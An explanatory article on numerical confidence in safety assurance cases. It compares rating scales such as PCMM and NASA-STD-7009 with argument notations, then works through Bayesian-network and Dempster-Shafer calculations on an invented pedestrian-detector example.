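# Numerical confidence in assurance arguments: Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer methods and Assurance 2.0

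## What do graded scores and assurance arguments each do, and why attach numbers to an argument?

An assurance case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system has some critical property. A safety case is an assurance case for safety. Developers write assurance cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, cars, medical devices and military equipment, and the people who approve these systems use the cases to help decide whether to allow them into service. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed attaching numbers to the statements in these arguments, so that one document gives both the reasons for trusting a system and a graded result.

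Engineers already had another kind of graded result, from rating scales. Looking at what scales and arguments each do alone makes it easier to see what a number might add to an argument.

### Two scales for trusting a simulation

A graded score is a level on an ordered scale, such as 0 to 4, that an assessor gives to a model, a component or a piece of evidence. Two well-documented scales come from computer simulation, where engineers simulate conditions they cannot test and someone then has to decide how far to trust the output.

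Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM). In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) split a simulation effort into six elements, each with a level from 0 to 3. Level 0 means the team relied on individual judgement. Level 1 requires some informal assessment of accuracy and completeness, level 2 some formal assessment, and level 3 formal assessment throughout, with independent reviewers. Each level has written descriptors for each element, and a team must satisfy the lower levels before claiming a higher one. An assessor who finds only half of the level 2 descriptors in place may give a score of 1.5.

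The table shows their worked example, with the level that the assessor found beside the level that the project needs.

| Element | What the assessor looks at | Found | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Features of the real system that the model omits or simplifies | 1 | 2 |
| Physics and material model fidelity | How far the models rest on physics and how much fitting to data they need | 2 | 2 |
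| Code verification | Faults in the algorithms and the software | 1 | 1 |
| Solution verification | Numerical errors and human slips in running the code | 0 | 2 |
| Model validation | How carefully the team compared results with experiments | 1 | 2 |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | How thoroughly the team traced uncertainties through to the output | 0 | 3 |

Oberkampf and colleagues colour each row by its shortfall: green for none, yellow for up to one level, pink for up to two and red for up to three. Here solution verification is pink and uncertainty quantification is red, so a project manager can quickly see where to spend money next.

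NASA began work on the other scale after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) uses eleven factors, each given a level from 0 to 4. Five concern how the team built the simulation: the pedigree of its data, verification, validation, technical review, and the management of the process and its products. The other six concern a particular use of the simulation: whether the use fits the simulation's purpose, the pedigree of the inputs, how well the team characterised uncertainty, how robust the results are, and again technical review and management.

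The validation factor shows how the levels work. At level 0 the evidence is insufficient. Level 1 requires only that the conceptual model suits the problem. Level 2 requires the results to agree with measurements from a representative system for at least some of the important quantities. Level 3 requires measurements on the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires agreement on every quantity, in the real operating environment, across the whole range of operation. A team must meet every condition for a level to reach it, so a team that meets only most of the conditions for level 3 stays at level 2. The scale is still in active use, and the accompanying handbook now includes guidance on applying the standard to artificial intelligence models (NASA, 2026).

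### What a score is good for, and where it fails

Scores can be compared across projects because assessors judge each project against the same written descriptors. Scoring is also quick. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper on trust in simulation architectures, says the PCMM quickly assesses a model's strengths and weaknesses. *Introduction to using the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* (Eckert, Mullins and colleagues, 2019) suggests about an hour of discussion for each of the six elements. A team can repeat the exercise every few months to track its progress, and can easily set a threshold, as the "Needed" column shows.

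A level alone doesn't include the reasons for it, which becomes a problem when someone has to act on the score. A reader who sees "Code verification: 1" has to guess which tests are missing. Oberkampf and colleagues found that users commonly thought a higher score meant more accurate predictions. In their hypothetical counterexample, a team starts to model how the strength of welded joints varies, and its score for uncertainty quantification rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are exactly as accurate as before, but the decision maker now has some idea of how uncertain they are. NASA (2010) likewise said that an early version of its own scale "does not purport to measure credibility" but rates the results and the rigour of the work behind them.

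Scores also leave out much of the context, though both scales include some of it. A PCMM assessor scores the simulation for one intended application, and NASA's scale has a factor for fitness to the proposed use. How much a given level matters in that application has to be judged separately. Oberkampf and colleagues deliberately keep project requirements out of the assessment to protect its objectivity. To decide how strictly a project should follow the standard, NASA uses a separate matrix that crosses the consequence of a bad decision (negligible to catastrophic) with the simulation's influence on that decision (negligible to controlling).

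Scores written as digits are also easy to average, but the average of ordinal levels has no clear meaning. Level 2 is above level 1, but the step from 0 to 1 need not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2, and a level of geometric fidelity need not be worth the same as a level of code verification. Oberkampf and colleagues compare averaging the levels to calculating a chain's breaking strength by averaging the strength of its links. They expect managers to demand a single figure anyway, so they propose that anyone who aggregates the scores always report the minimum, mean and maximum together. In their example of four subsystems, with 24 scores in all, the result is (0.0, 1.1, 2.0), and the mean alone would not show that some scores were zero. NASA advises against combining its factors at all.

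The PCMM has only one rule for how its items bear on one another. The levels for validation and uncertainty quantification may each be at most two above the lower of the two verification levels. This is sensible, because agreement between a simulation and an experiment is weak evidence if the code may be faulty or the numerical error large. The whole assessment should use this kind of reasoning, but no other rule connects the six levels, and nobody can derive from them whether the simulation is good enough to rely on.

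The scores are also less comparable than they look. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013) revised the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* because Sandia's assessments still differed significantly in approach and rigour, and seemed to have little impact. Two projects with the same level may have had very different assessors. By 2019 Eckert and colleagues were teaching the six elements as lists of questions about evidence, and told their audience that the PCMM is not "an absolute number or a score". This moved the PCMM away from a rating scale and towards something more like an argument.

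### Claims, argument steps and evidence

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes three components of an assurance case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is what the developers know about the system's design, construction and testing. The argument connects claims to evidence through argument steps, each of which uses evidence or lower-level subclaims to justify one claim, called the parent claim. The conclusion, or top claim, could be that the system is safe enough to use.

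Rushby contrasts assurance arguments with guidelines. Software on commercial aircraft follows a guideline called DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. It specifies the evidence a developer has to produce but includes no explicit account of why that evidence is enough. This has worked very well for familiar aircraft, and Rushby knows of no serious airliner incident that investigators have traced to faulty software rather than faulty requirements. That record doesn't cover new kinds of systems, so someone has to explain why the evidence for them is enough.

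Rushby tries this on one section of DO-178C, about reviews of the software's high-level requirements. The claim, as he reconstructs it, is that the high-level requirements correctly represent the requirements for the system as a whole. Two subclaims provide most of the support: everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the software requirements, and the software requirements contain nothing extraneous. The section has five other objectives whose purpose is not obvious. One is that the requirements be verifiable, which does not bear on whether the two documents match. Reconstructing the argument led Rushby to ask why this objective is there, which working through a checklist would not have done. He reads it as a reason for more confidence that the reviewers could carry out the main comparison properly.

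Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram in one of two notations: Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), developed by the consultancy Adelard, or the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York. The diagrams differ mainly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows. CAE users tend to put more into the written justification of each step, while GSN conveys more of the meaning through the diagram's layout. Accordingly, CAE guidance offers building blocks for single steps, such as splitting a claim about an aircraft into claims about flight, ground operation and the transition between them, provided that no other mode exists. GSN guidance offers patterns for whole arguments, each with critical questions for the writer to consider before using it.

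### What an argument is good for, and where it fails

An argument contains the reasons that a score leaves out, and it can be closely fitted to its context. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for safety-critical systems, requires writers to justify any difference between the setting of the evidence and the setting of the claim. For example, someone who tested brakes on dry roads has to explain why the results support a claim about wet roads. An argument also makes gaps visible, because readers can see which subclaims have no support. Critics can challenge a particular step, and the SCSC guidance includes a chapter on doing this deliberately by writing counter-arguments into the case.

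Assurance cases grow so large that teams commonly write a separate report to summarise them, and Rushby considers it impractical for one person to develop and manage a large one. They are also hard to compare. SCSC finds no agreed structure, format or notation, and Rushby complains that parts of both CAE and GSN have either no precise meaning or whatever meaning a particular software tool gives them.

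Another weakness is that the diagram does not show how strong the argument is. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) opens with a skeletal GSN case. Its top claim, that a system is safe, is supported by two subclaims, that the developers have eliminated hazard A and that they have eliminated hazard B, with evidence beneath them. The diagram would look the same whether the tests for hazard B had taken a year or an afternoon. Logic alone cannot determine how sure a reader should be, because most steps in an assurance case are inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim likely without proving it. Rushby finds no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess such arguments.

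Assurance arguments are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a belief and overlook what counts against it, because the writer starts from the conclusion and collects evidence for it. SCSC warns that searching for support can itself reduce the confidence a case deserves. Rushby treats the bias as a separate problem from judging inductive strength, so a better way of measuring strength would not remove it.

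| | Graded scores | Assurance arguments |
|---|---|---|
| **Strengths** | Comparable across projects | Give reasons |
| | Quick to produce and read | Fit the context |
| | Easy to track over time | Show gaps |
| | Easy to set thresholds on | Open to challenge, step by step |
| **Weaknesses** | Hide the reasons | Long |
| | Leave out much of the context | Hard to compare |
| | Invite averaging of ordinal levels | No measure of strength |
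| | No account of how items combine | Prone to confirmation bias |

### The case for a number

Graded scores and assurance arguments nearly complement each other, which is why combining them is tempting. A figure on the top claim would give readers something to compare and track. The argument would give the reasons for the figure, and its structure would determine how the items combine. Confirmation bias is the exception, because adding a number does not by itself make a writer look for contrary evidence.

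Practitioners were asking for a way to assess confidence well before the methods had settled. Goodenough and colleagues report that in 2011 Wassyng and colleagues complained that safety cases fell short of proper engineering because they lacked any objective and repeatable assessment of how confident one should be. At the time, practitioners often did no more than mark the evidence in a diagram with traffic-light colours. Goodenough and colleagues add that a team cannot decide where to spend its limited effort if it cannot tell how much each piece of evidence contributes.

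Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, make the fullest recent case for attaching numbers to an argument, though a modest one. In Assurance 2.0, their method for writing and checking assurance cases, numerical assessment comes only after the argument has passed its logical checks. They want numbers mainly for graduated decisions. Aviation, industrial control and car-making all sort software into levels by risk, with less demanding assurance at the lower levels. A developer who relaxes the evidence for a low-risk item ought to know roughly how much confidence is lost. A number for every claim also shows which parts of the argument are weak, and how much confidence in the conclusion would change if one item of evidence turned out worse than expected.

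One of their two historical examples supports using numbers, and the other warns against relying on them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to a major strategic failure. A percentage would have been harder to misread. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers expressed serious concerns in words about seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Critics of quantification fear this second kind of failure, in which a false sense of precision suppresses judgement. The two cases suggest that a number should be trusted only as far as someone can justify it, and an argument is one way to do so. Whether the methods produce justified numbers depends on their arithmetic and their inputs.

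### What the number means

Bloomfield and Rushby use "confidence" to mean the assessor's degree of belief that a claim is true, expressed as a probability. They insist that it is a subjective judgement, preferably reached by consensus among several assessors, and not a measured frequency. Doubt is one minus confidence. Goodenough and colleagues point out that "confidence" could instead mean how well justified the belief is. They propose measuring confidence by how many defeaters the developers have identified and eliminated. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim or an argument step might be wrong.

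Probability can also appear inside a claim, where it is easy to confuse with confidence in the claim. An example is the claim that a shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the system has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby call the treatment of such figures internal, and the argument supports them with specific theories, such as a statistical theory of testing. Confidence, the assessor's belief that the whole claim is true, including the figure, is external.

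Suppose that the assessor has 95% confidence in this claim. The remaining 5% is doubt about the claim, and it does not mean that the system fails on 5% of demands. If the claim is false, the system might fail once in 9,000 demands, which would hardly matter, or it might fail every time. Elementary probability shows how the two figures interact. The assessor's probability that the system fails on the next demand is at most

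0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.050095

where the second term assumes the worst, a system that always fails if the claim is false. Almost the whole of this bound comes from the doubt. Someone who hears only "one in 10,000" has missed the larger part of what could go wrong, and someone who hears only "95% confident" does not know what the confidence is about.

Confidence therefore applies to a claim as worded. If the developers weaken the claim to one failure in 1,000 demands, the same evidence supports a higher figure. Earlier work by Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, which Goodenough and colleagues summarise, uses the principle that showing a system meets a strict reliability level justifies more confidence that it meets a looser one. A high confidence figure can therefore reflect strong evidence or an undemanding claim, so comparing two systems' figures means little unless their claims match.

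### An invented example: the pedestrian detector

The methods for calculating confidence are easier to compare when applied to the same example, so this section uses an invented one with invented figures. A manufacturer wants to claim that a pedestrian detector for cars meets its required miss rate in stated conditions, such as daylight and dry weather on city streets. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians that the detector fails to detect. That probability is part of the claim itself, while the figures below are all levels of confidence.

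- **Track tests.** Alone, with their scoring taken at face value, these would give 95% confidence in the claim.
- **Simulation tests.** Alone, and on the same footing, these would give 90%.
- **Labelled data.** The engineers score both sets of tests against the same data, in which people have marked where the pedestrians are. Confidence that this data is sound is 90%.

Track tests may catch what a simulation misses, so the two together should give more confidence than either alone. But both depend on the same labelled data, so wrong labels would make both sets of results unreliable. A rating scale would list three levels without showing this dependence. A GSN or CAE diagram could show the dependence, but not how much it should reduce confidence. Bayesian belief networks, Dempster-Shafer methods and Assurance 2.0 are three ways of turning inputs like these into a figure for the top claim,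 and they differ in how they treat dependence between the tests and what is unknown.

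## How does a Bayesian belief network calculate confidence in a claim?

A Bayesian belief network is a graph of uncertain variables, with probabilities that describe how each one depends on others. An assessor draws the graph and supplies the probabilities. Software then uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how observing some of the variables should change the assessor's belief in the rest.

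Bayesian networks suit safety evidence because that evidence often has more than one explanation. The tutorial *Safety Arguments* gives the example of the number of defects found in testing, which depends on how many defects the developers introduced and how accurate the testing was. A low number could come from good software or from poor testing, and a network divides belief between the two explanations. In *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues applied the method to computers in nuclear plants. They valued it because it combines a formal probability model with a diagram that is easy to understand, and because efficient software was already available.

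### Nodes, arcs and tables

Each node in the graph is a variable, such as whether a claim is true or whether a test campaign ended without failures. An arrow, or arc, from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends on the value of the first. A node with incoming arrows has a conditional probability table, which gives its probability for each combination of values of the nodes those arrows come from. A node with no incoming arrows has only a prior, the assessor's probability before seeing any evidence.

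A missing arrow also represents an assumption. If no arrow runs between two test results, the assessor is assuming that one result gives no further information about the other once the values of the nodes feeding into both are known. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) lists 26 independence assumptions for a graph of only six nodes, and an expert who approves the graph accepts all of them.

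The software multiplies the relevant table entries to get a probability for every complete combination of values. When an observation comes in, the software discards the combinations that contradict it and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. The new confidence in the claim is the total probability of the remaining combinations in which the claim is true.

### The pedestrian detector as a network

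The network for the pedestrian detector needs four nodes: whether the claim about its miss rate is true, whether the labelled data is sound, whether the track tests pass and whether the simulation tests pass. Arrows run from the claim and the labelled data to both test results. They follow the direction of influence, because a detector that meets its required miss rate is more likely to pass the tests. In an assurance argument, support runs the other way, from the tests up to the claim.

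The assessor starts with 50% confidence in the claim and 90% confidence in the labels. The invented tables for the two test nodes are:

| Labels | Claim | Track tests pass | Simulation tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | True | 95% | 90% |
| Sound | False | 5% | 10% |
| Bad | True or false | 80% | 80% |

With bad labels the result has nothing to do with the detector's real performance, so the chance of passing is the same either way.

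Suppose first that the assessor treats the labels as certainly sound, and both tests pass. The probability of two passes is

- if the claim is true: 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855
- if the claim is false: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

The prior is 50%, so both cases start with equal weight and confidence in the claim is 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.005) = 99.4%.

Now include the 10% chance that the labels are bad. In that case both tests pass with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, whether or not the claim is true. The probability of two passes becomes

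- if the claim is true: 0.9 × 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.8335
- if the claim is false: 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.0685

Confidence is 0.8335 / (0.8335 + 0.0685) = 92.4%. Doubt has risen from 0.6% to 7.6%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the labels are bad.

Part of this change would occur even if the tests did not share their labels. If separate teams had labelled the data for each test, and each set had an independent 90% chance of being sound, two passes would give 97.5% confidence. Sharing the labels causes the further drop to 92.4%, because one labelling mistake can spoil both tests.

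The two passes also lower confidence that the labels are sound, from 90% to 85.8%, because that result is more likely with bad labels (64%) than with sound ones (43%, averaged over the claim being true or false).

A team can use the network to decide what to do next. Passing a second round of track tests scored against the same labels would raise confidence only from 92.4% to 93.8%. If the team instead checked the labels and became 99% sure of them, the two existing passes would give 98.7% confidence. *Experimental Design using Bayesian Network Simulation-based Assurance Cases* (Gattani, 2023) uses networks to estimate how many experiments a team needs for a chosen level of confidence.

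All these results depend on the prior. An assessor who began with 20% confidence in the claim would reach only 75.3% after the same two passes, so the source of the input probabilities matters a good deal.

### Drawing the network directly

Several proposals use a network in place of an argument diagram. The European SERENE Project (1996–1999) developed a method for representing the safety argument for a programmable electronic system as a Bayesian network. SERENE Partners' *The SERENE Method Manual* (1999) supplies patterns, called idioms, for analysts to adapt to their own system. CORDIS's *Safety and risk evaluation using Bayesian nets*, the European Commission's record of the project, describes the method as a way of preparing a safety argument, so the network was meant to serve as the argument itself.

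Guo (2003) also proposed a network as a replacement for notations such as GSN. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA survey of twelve methods, describes one of Guo's examples. In that example, the quality of the requirement for a safety function depends on omissions, misunderstandings, conflicts, and the quality of the overall safety requirement.

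Hobbs and Lloyd (2012) also represent the argument as a network, with basic evidence at its edges. Their main addition is to suggest filling each claim's probability table from a formula, either a noisy-or or a noisy-and. Without a formula, a true-or-false claim with ten true-or-false subclaims needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of true and false subclaims, which is too many for anyone to estimate sensibly.

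An ordinary "or" makes a claim true whenever at least one subclaim is true. A noisy-or makes it only probable. As Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, explain, the analyst gives each subclaim a link weight, which is how far it raises belief in the parent claim when it alone is true. The analyst also sets a leakage, the belief that the parent claim is true even if every subclaim is false. In its standard form the formula is

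probability of the parent claim = 1 − (1 − leakage) × (1 − weight) for each true subclaim, all multiplied together

In a noisy-or with a leakage of 0.05 and two subclaims weighted 0.9 and 0.7, the table entry when both are true is 1 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.9715. When only the first is true it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.905, and when neither is true it is 0.05. In a noisy-and, the probability of the parent claim is 1 minus the leakage when every subclaim is true, and each false subclaim lowers it according to its weight.

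Ten subclaims now need twelve decisions: ten weights, a leakage value and the choice of formula. Diemert and Weber estimate that a whole argument with about 226 claims and 132 items of evidence, a typical size among published cases, still needs up to 971 decisions. If a tool's default settings were good enough for four in five argument steps, it would need about 480.

The saving comes from assuming that each subclaim affects the parent claim separately, so neither formula can represent the fact that two tests share their labels. An analyst who knows about the shared labels has to add a node for them and draw the arrows from it.

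### Copying the network from an argument

Other proposals start from an existing argument. Denney, Pai and Habli (2011) build a network that roughly mirrors the argument. Each node at the edge represents one source of uncertainty, and the analyst rates confidence in it on a five-point scale from very low to very high. Every other node is a weighted average of the nodes that support it. In the example that Graydon and Holloway describe, confidence that a computation is correct is the weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in a proof.

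Zhao and colleagues (2012) first rewrite the argument using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, in which a claim rests on data and a warrant states why the data supports the claim. The analyst then applies a standard network pattern to each claim with its data and warrant, fills in the probabilities and runs the software. Graydon and Holloway found inputs for which both this method and SERENE give implausible results.

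Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a network is justified only if it represents how subclaims depend on one another. An argument diagram shows which subclaims support which claim but usually not these dependencies, so a network copied from the diagram lacks them too. They say that the method of Denney and colleagues adds the complexity of networks without their chief merit, and that the standard patterns of Zhao and colleagues have the same fault.

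A simplified version of the averaging rule can overstate confidence when one support depends on another. Suppose the detector argument has three supports with equal weight: the track tests at 95%, the simulation tests at 90% and the labels at 90%. Their average is 91.7%, which happens to be close to the 92.4% from the full network. If the assessor then learns that the labels are certainly bad, both test results become worthless and the full network returns to its prior of 50%, but the average, with zero for the labels, only falls to 61.7%.

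The objection is weaker when the diagram shows two subclaims resting on the same item, as a diagram for the detector could, because copying the diagram would keep that connection. But arguments often omit such connections, especially when the common cause is a mistake that nobody has written down as a claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that people have to draw the dependencies, because no automatic procedure can recover information that the argument doesn't contain. They would keep the written argument and build a network only for steps whose subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways. Trying to draw the network should reveal which steps those are. This takes more effort than copying the argument directly into a network, and the result depends on the analysts thinking of the right connections. But it keeps the written reasons for each step, which are easy to lose when the network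 is the only representation of the argument.

### Asking "what if" about a test oracle

Bloomfield and Rushby's own example concerns software testing. A test oracle is the means of checking whether the software's output is right, such as a second program or a list of expected results. Developers derive both the software and the oracle from the same specification, so an error in the specification can make both wrong. The software then produces the wrong output but still passes the test.

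The basic network has four nodes. The specification has a 99% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the system is correct with probability 99% and the oracle with probability 95%. If it is incorrect, those figures fall to 50% and 2%. The chance that testing succeeds depends on both the system and the oracle:

| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct system** | 100% | 50% |
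| **Incorrect system** | 5% | 30% |

In a "what if" analysis, the assessor fixes one node at a chosen value and sees how the others change. Fixing the system as incorrect shows how often an incorrect system would pass testing. Fixing the test result as a pass or a failure shows how much confidence the assessor should then have in the system.

With these tables, an incorrect system passes 14.1% of the time. If the oracle's quality were independent of the system's, the figure would be only 6.5%. The difference comes from the shared specification. When the system is incorrect, the chance that the specification is also wrong rises from 1% to about 34%, and the chance of a bad oracle rises from 6% to about 36%.

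The December 2025 edition of the report prints a different answer, 33.07%. The printed tables can't produce it, because the chance that an incorrect system passes must be a mixture of 5% and 30% and so must lie between them. Recalculating the four-node network from the printed tables gives:

| Result | Printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| An incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 14.1% |
| A correct system passes | 98.53% | 97.3% |
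| The system is correct, given a pass | 99.49% | 99.8% |
| The system is correct, given a failure | 59.21% | 67.8% |

A five-node network produces these four results, and four more that the report prints for a later version of the network, when the 30% entry is replaced with 85.7%. That number equals 30/35, so the software may have rescaled the entries 30 and 5 to sum to one, though this is a guess.

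The slip has little effect on the confidence after a pass, which is the figure most readers would look at. The chance of accepting an incorrect system more than doubles, but this confidence differs by only 0.3 percentage points, because the assumed figures already make the system 98.5% likely to be correct before any testing. A reader who wants to know how good the tests are has to look at how often they would pass an incorrect system.

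The fifth node is the testability of the specification, meaning how likely tests derived from the specification are to reveal whether it is right. Bloomfield and Rushby add this node because the oracle matters a great deal in the model and is hard to assess directly. In the printed results, requiring high testability before testing begins reduces the chance of accepting an incorrect system from 33.07% to 13.33%. The printed tables give a reduction from 13.7% to 7.6%, so the requirement still helps despite the error. A specification that is hard to test also tends to produce a poor oracle, which suggests another reason for the DO-178C objectives on verifiable requirements.

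Bloomfield and Rushby say that they plucked the probabilities "from the air" and care more about the relationships among them. That is an adequate defence of the testability result, which has the same direction with either set of numbers, but it doesn't justify quoting the 33.07%.

### When more good news adds little or does harm

Bloomfield and Rushby adapted their network from one by Littlewood and Wright, who studied how far a second line of evidence should raise confidence. The original has a node for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software matches its specification, and a node for accepting the claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Littlewood and Wright concentrate on the ideal outcome, in which testing finds no failures and verification succeeds.

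Some of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. If the specification is incorrect, verification always succeeds, however bad the system is. If the oracle is incorrect, testing never reports a failure. If the oracle is correct, a system that fails on each demand with probability *s* has a probability of (1 − *s*)ⁿ of passing all *n* tests. A system exactly at the claimed limit would pass all 4,602 tests only about 1% of the time.

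A second line of evidence can considerably reduce doubt in a claim. In one example with 4,602 tests, verification and testing each leave a doubt of 0.12 on their own, and together they leave 0.045. That is still about three times the 0.0144 an assessor would get by multiplying the two doubts as if the lines of evidence were independent.

Even the 0.045 depends on a favourable assumption. Littlewood and Wright describe the correctness of the specification and of the oracle as positively associated in this example, but the probabilities they print make the association negative. The oracle has a 29% chance of being faulty when the specification is faulty and a 62% chance when the specification is correct. Reversing the association in their formula, while keeping the overall chance of each fault the same, gives a doubt of 0.091 after both lines of evidence, which removes most of the improvement.

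Another of their examples shows how strongly the result depends on this association. They fix the chance of a faulty specification at 20% and assume that verification makes no mistakes when the specification is correct. If the oracle is always sound when the specification is faulty, the doubt that remains after both lines of evidence is 0.00022. If the oracle is always faulty in those cases, the doubt is 0.098, more than 400 times as much.

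Littlewood and Wright then searched for cases in which good news fails to help. Two of them are shown here as confidence in the claim:

| Evidence received | Case A: 10,006 tests | Case B: 19,921 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 | 0.59125 |
| Successful verification only | 0.9659 | 0.67018 |
| Failure-free testing only | 0.999627 | 0.70759 |
| Both | 0.9671 | 0.67025 |

In case A, each line of evidence is strongly favourable alone, yet adding verification to testing lowers confidence from 0.9996 to 0.9671. The assessor starts out almost certain that the specification is correct, but also believes that a perfect system is very unlikely and that almost nothing short of perfect would pass verification against a correct specification. Verification therefore has a less than 1% chance of succeeding if the specification is correct, but is certain to succeed if the specification is wrong. When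 verification succeeds, the probability that the specification is wrong rises from 0.03% to nearly 4%. An incorrect specification also makes a bad oracle and a bad system more likely, so the earlier test results become much weaker evidence.

In Case B, nearly 20,000 failure-free tests add only 0.00007 to the confidence of someone who already has the verification result. Almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the specification is incorrect, and this assessor believes that if it is, the oracle is almost certainly incorrect too. The tests would then have passed anyway, so passing them is no evidence against that possibility.

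A single line of evidence can lower confidence in the same way. In another example, 17,921 failure-free tests reduce confidence from 0.996 to 0.668, because the assessor's probability that the oracle is faulty rises from under 1% to 47%.

The detector network can produce this effect with two changes. Suppose that bad labels make every test pass, and that the simulation tests are so hard that, with sound labels, the detector passes them 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. Passing the track tests alone gives 86.8% confidence in the claim. Passing the simulation tests as well gives

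(0.9 × 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.1) = 0.613 / 0.731 = 83.9%

Good and bad detectors pass the simulation tests at similar rates, so a pass gives the claim little direct support. Even a good detector would often fail these tests, so a pass also raises the probability that the labels are bad, from 18% to 27%. The second effect is larger, so confidence in the claim falls.

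Two lines of argument are not guaranteed to give at least as much confidence as the stronger one alone. Redundant equipment, the analogy that makes a second line of evidence attractive, does have such a guarantee. If either of two protection channels can shut a plant down, the pair is at least as reliable as the better channel. In Littlewood and Wright's searches, adding favourable testing to favourable verification never lowered confidence. They suspect that it never can in their model, but they proved this only for the claim that the system never fails, where passing a test cannot count against the claim because a perfect system passes every test.

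It is unclear how often real assessors hold beliefs like these. Littlewood and Wright say that some of their figures look unrealistic, such as the near certainty about the specification in case A, and that the pessimistic assumptions may exaggerate the effect. They could trace a fall in confidence to its cause because they worked out the result algebraically for any values of twelve parameters. They warn that an analyst who runs a network in the usual way, by filling in one set of tables, gets a single figure that would not show that the second line of evidence had reduced confidence.

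## How do Dempster-Shafer methods represent missing evidence?

Dempster-Shafer theory divides belief among a claim, its negation and "cannot tell". Arthur Dempster published the mathematics in 1967, and Glenn Shafer extended it in 1976. The "cannot tell" option makes the theory attractive for assurance because an assessor who knows nothing can assign all belief to it, instead of choosing a prior for the claim as a Bayesian network requires.

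### Mass, belief and plausibility

The assessor distributes one unit of mass over sets of possible answers. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) give the example of an indicator light in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*. The assessor puts 0.2 on the set {on}, 0.5 on {off} and the remaining 0.3 on {on, off}. The set {on, off} means the light is either on or off, but the assessor cannot say which.

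Belief in an answer is the mass that supports it outright, so belief that the light is on is 0.2. Plausibility is all the mass that does not contradict the answer, here 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. It always equals one minus the belief in the opposite answer. Belief is the lower limit and plausibility is the upper limit, and the gap between them is the mass the assessor could not place. For a claim that is either true or false, the three shares are belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

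The three shares separate two situations that a single probability confuses. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, calculate the shares from counts of evidence. With *r* favourable items, *s* unfavourable items and a constant *W*, usually 2,

belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

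| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 item for, 1 against | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 50 items for, 50 against | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The last column is belief plus half the uncertainty. The half is a base rate, the probability the assessor would use with no evidence. The result is 0.5 in every row, but a team in the first row needs to run tests, while a team in the last row has plenty of results and needs to find out why they disagree.

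### Combining the detector's two tests

Dempster's rule combines the masses from two sources. It multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other, and gives each product to the set of answers on which the two agree. Some pairs have no answer in common, and their products add up to the conflict, K. The rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to sum to one:

m(X) = [sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all pairs A, B whose overlap is X] / (1 − K)

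The order in which an analyst combines several sources does not affect the result, and a source with all its mass on "cannot tell" leaves the result unchanged. The rule is undefined when K is exactly 1. *Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules* states that the rule is meant for sources that are independent and equally reliable.

Suppose the detector passes its track tests, and the assessor assigns 0.95 to the claim and 0.05 to "cannot tell". The detector also passes its simulation tests, for which the assessor assigns 0.90 and 0.10. The two assignments don't conflict, and the claim is left undecided only by the product of the two "cannot tell" values, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Belief in the claim is therefore 0.995.

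This takes the labelled data for granted. To allow for it, the assessor discounts the combined result, multiplying the belief by 0.9 and moving what is left to "cannot tell":

- belief: 0.9 × 0.995 = 0.8955
- disbelief: 0
- uncertainty: 0.1045

Plausibility is 1 because no evidence counts against the claim. Discounting each test before combining them would have given 1 − (0.145 × 0.19) = 0.972, which is too high because it treats the shared labels as two independent sets. Dempster's rule does not correct for shared labels, so the analyst has to combine the tests first and then discount the result.

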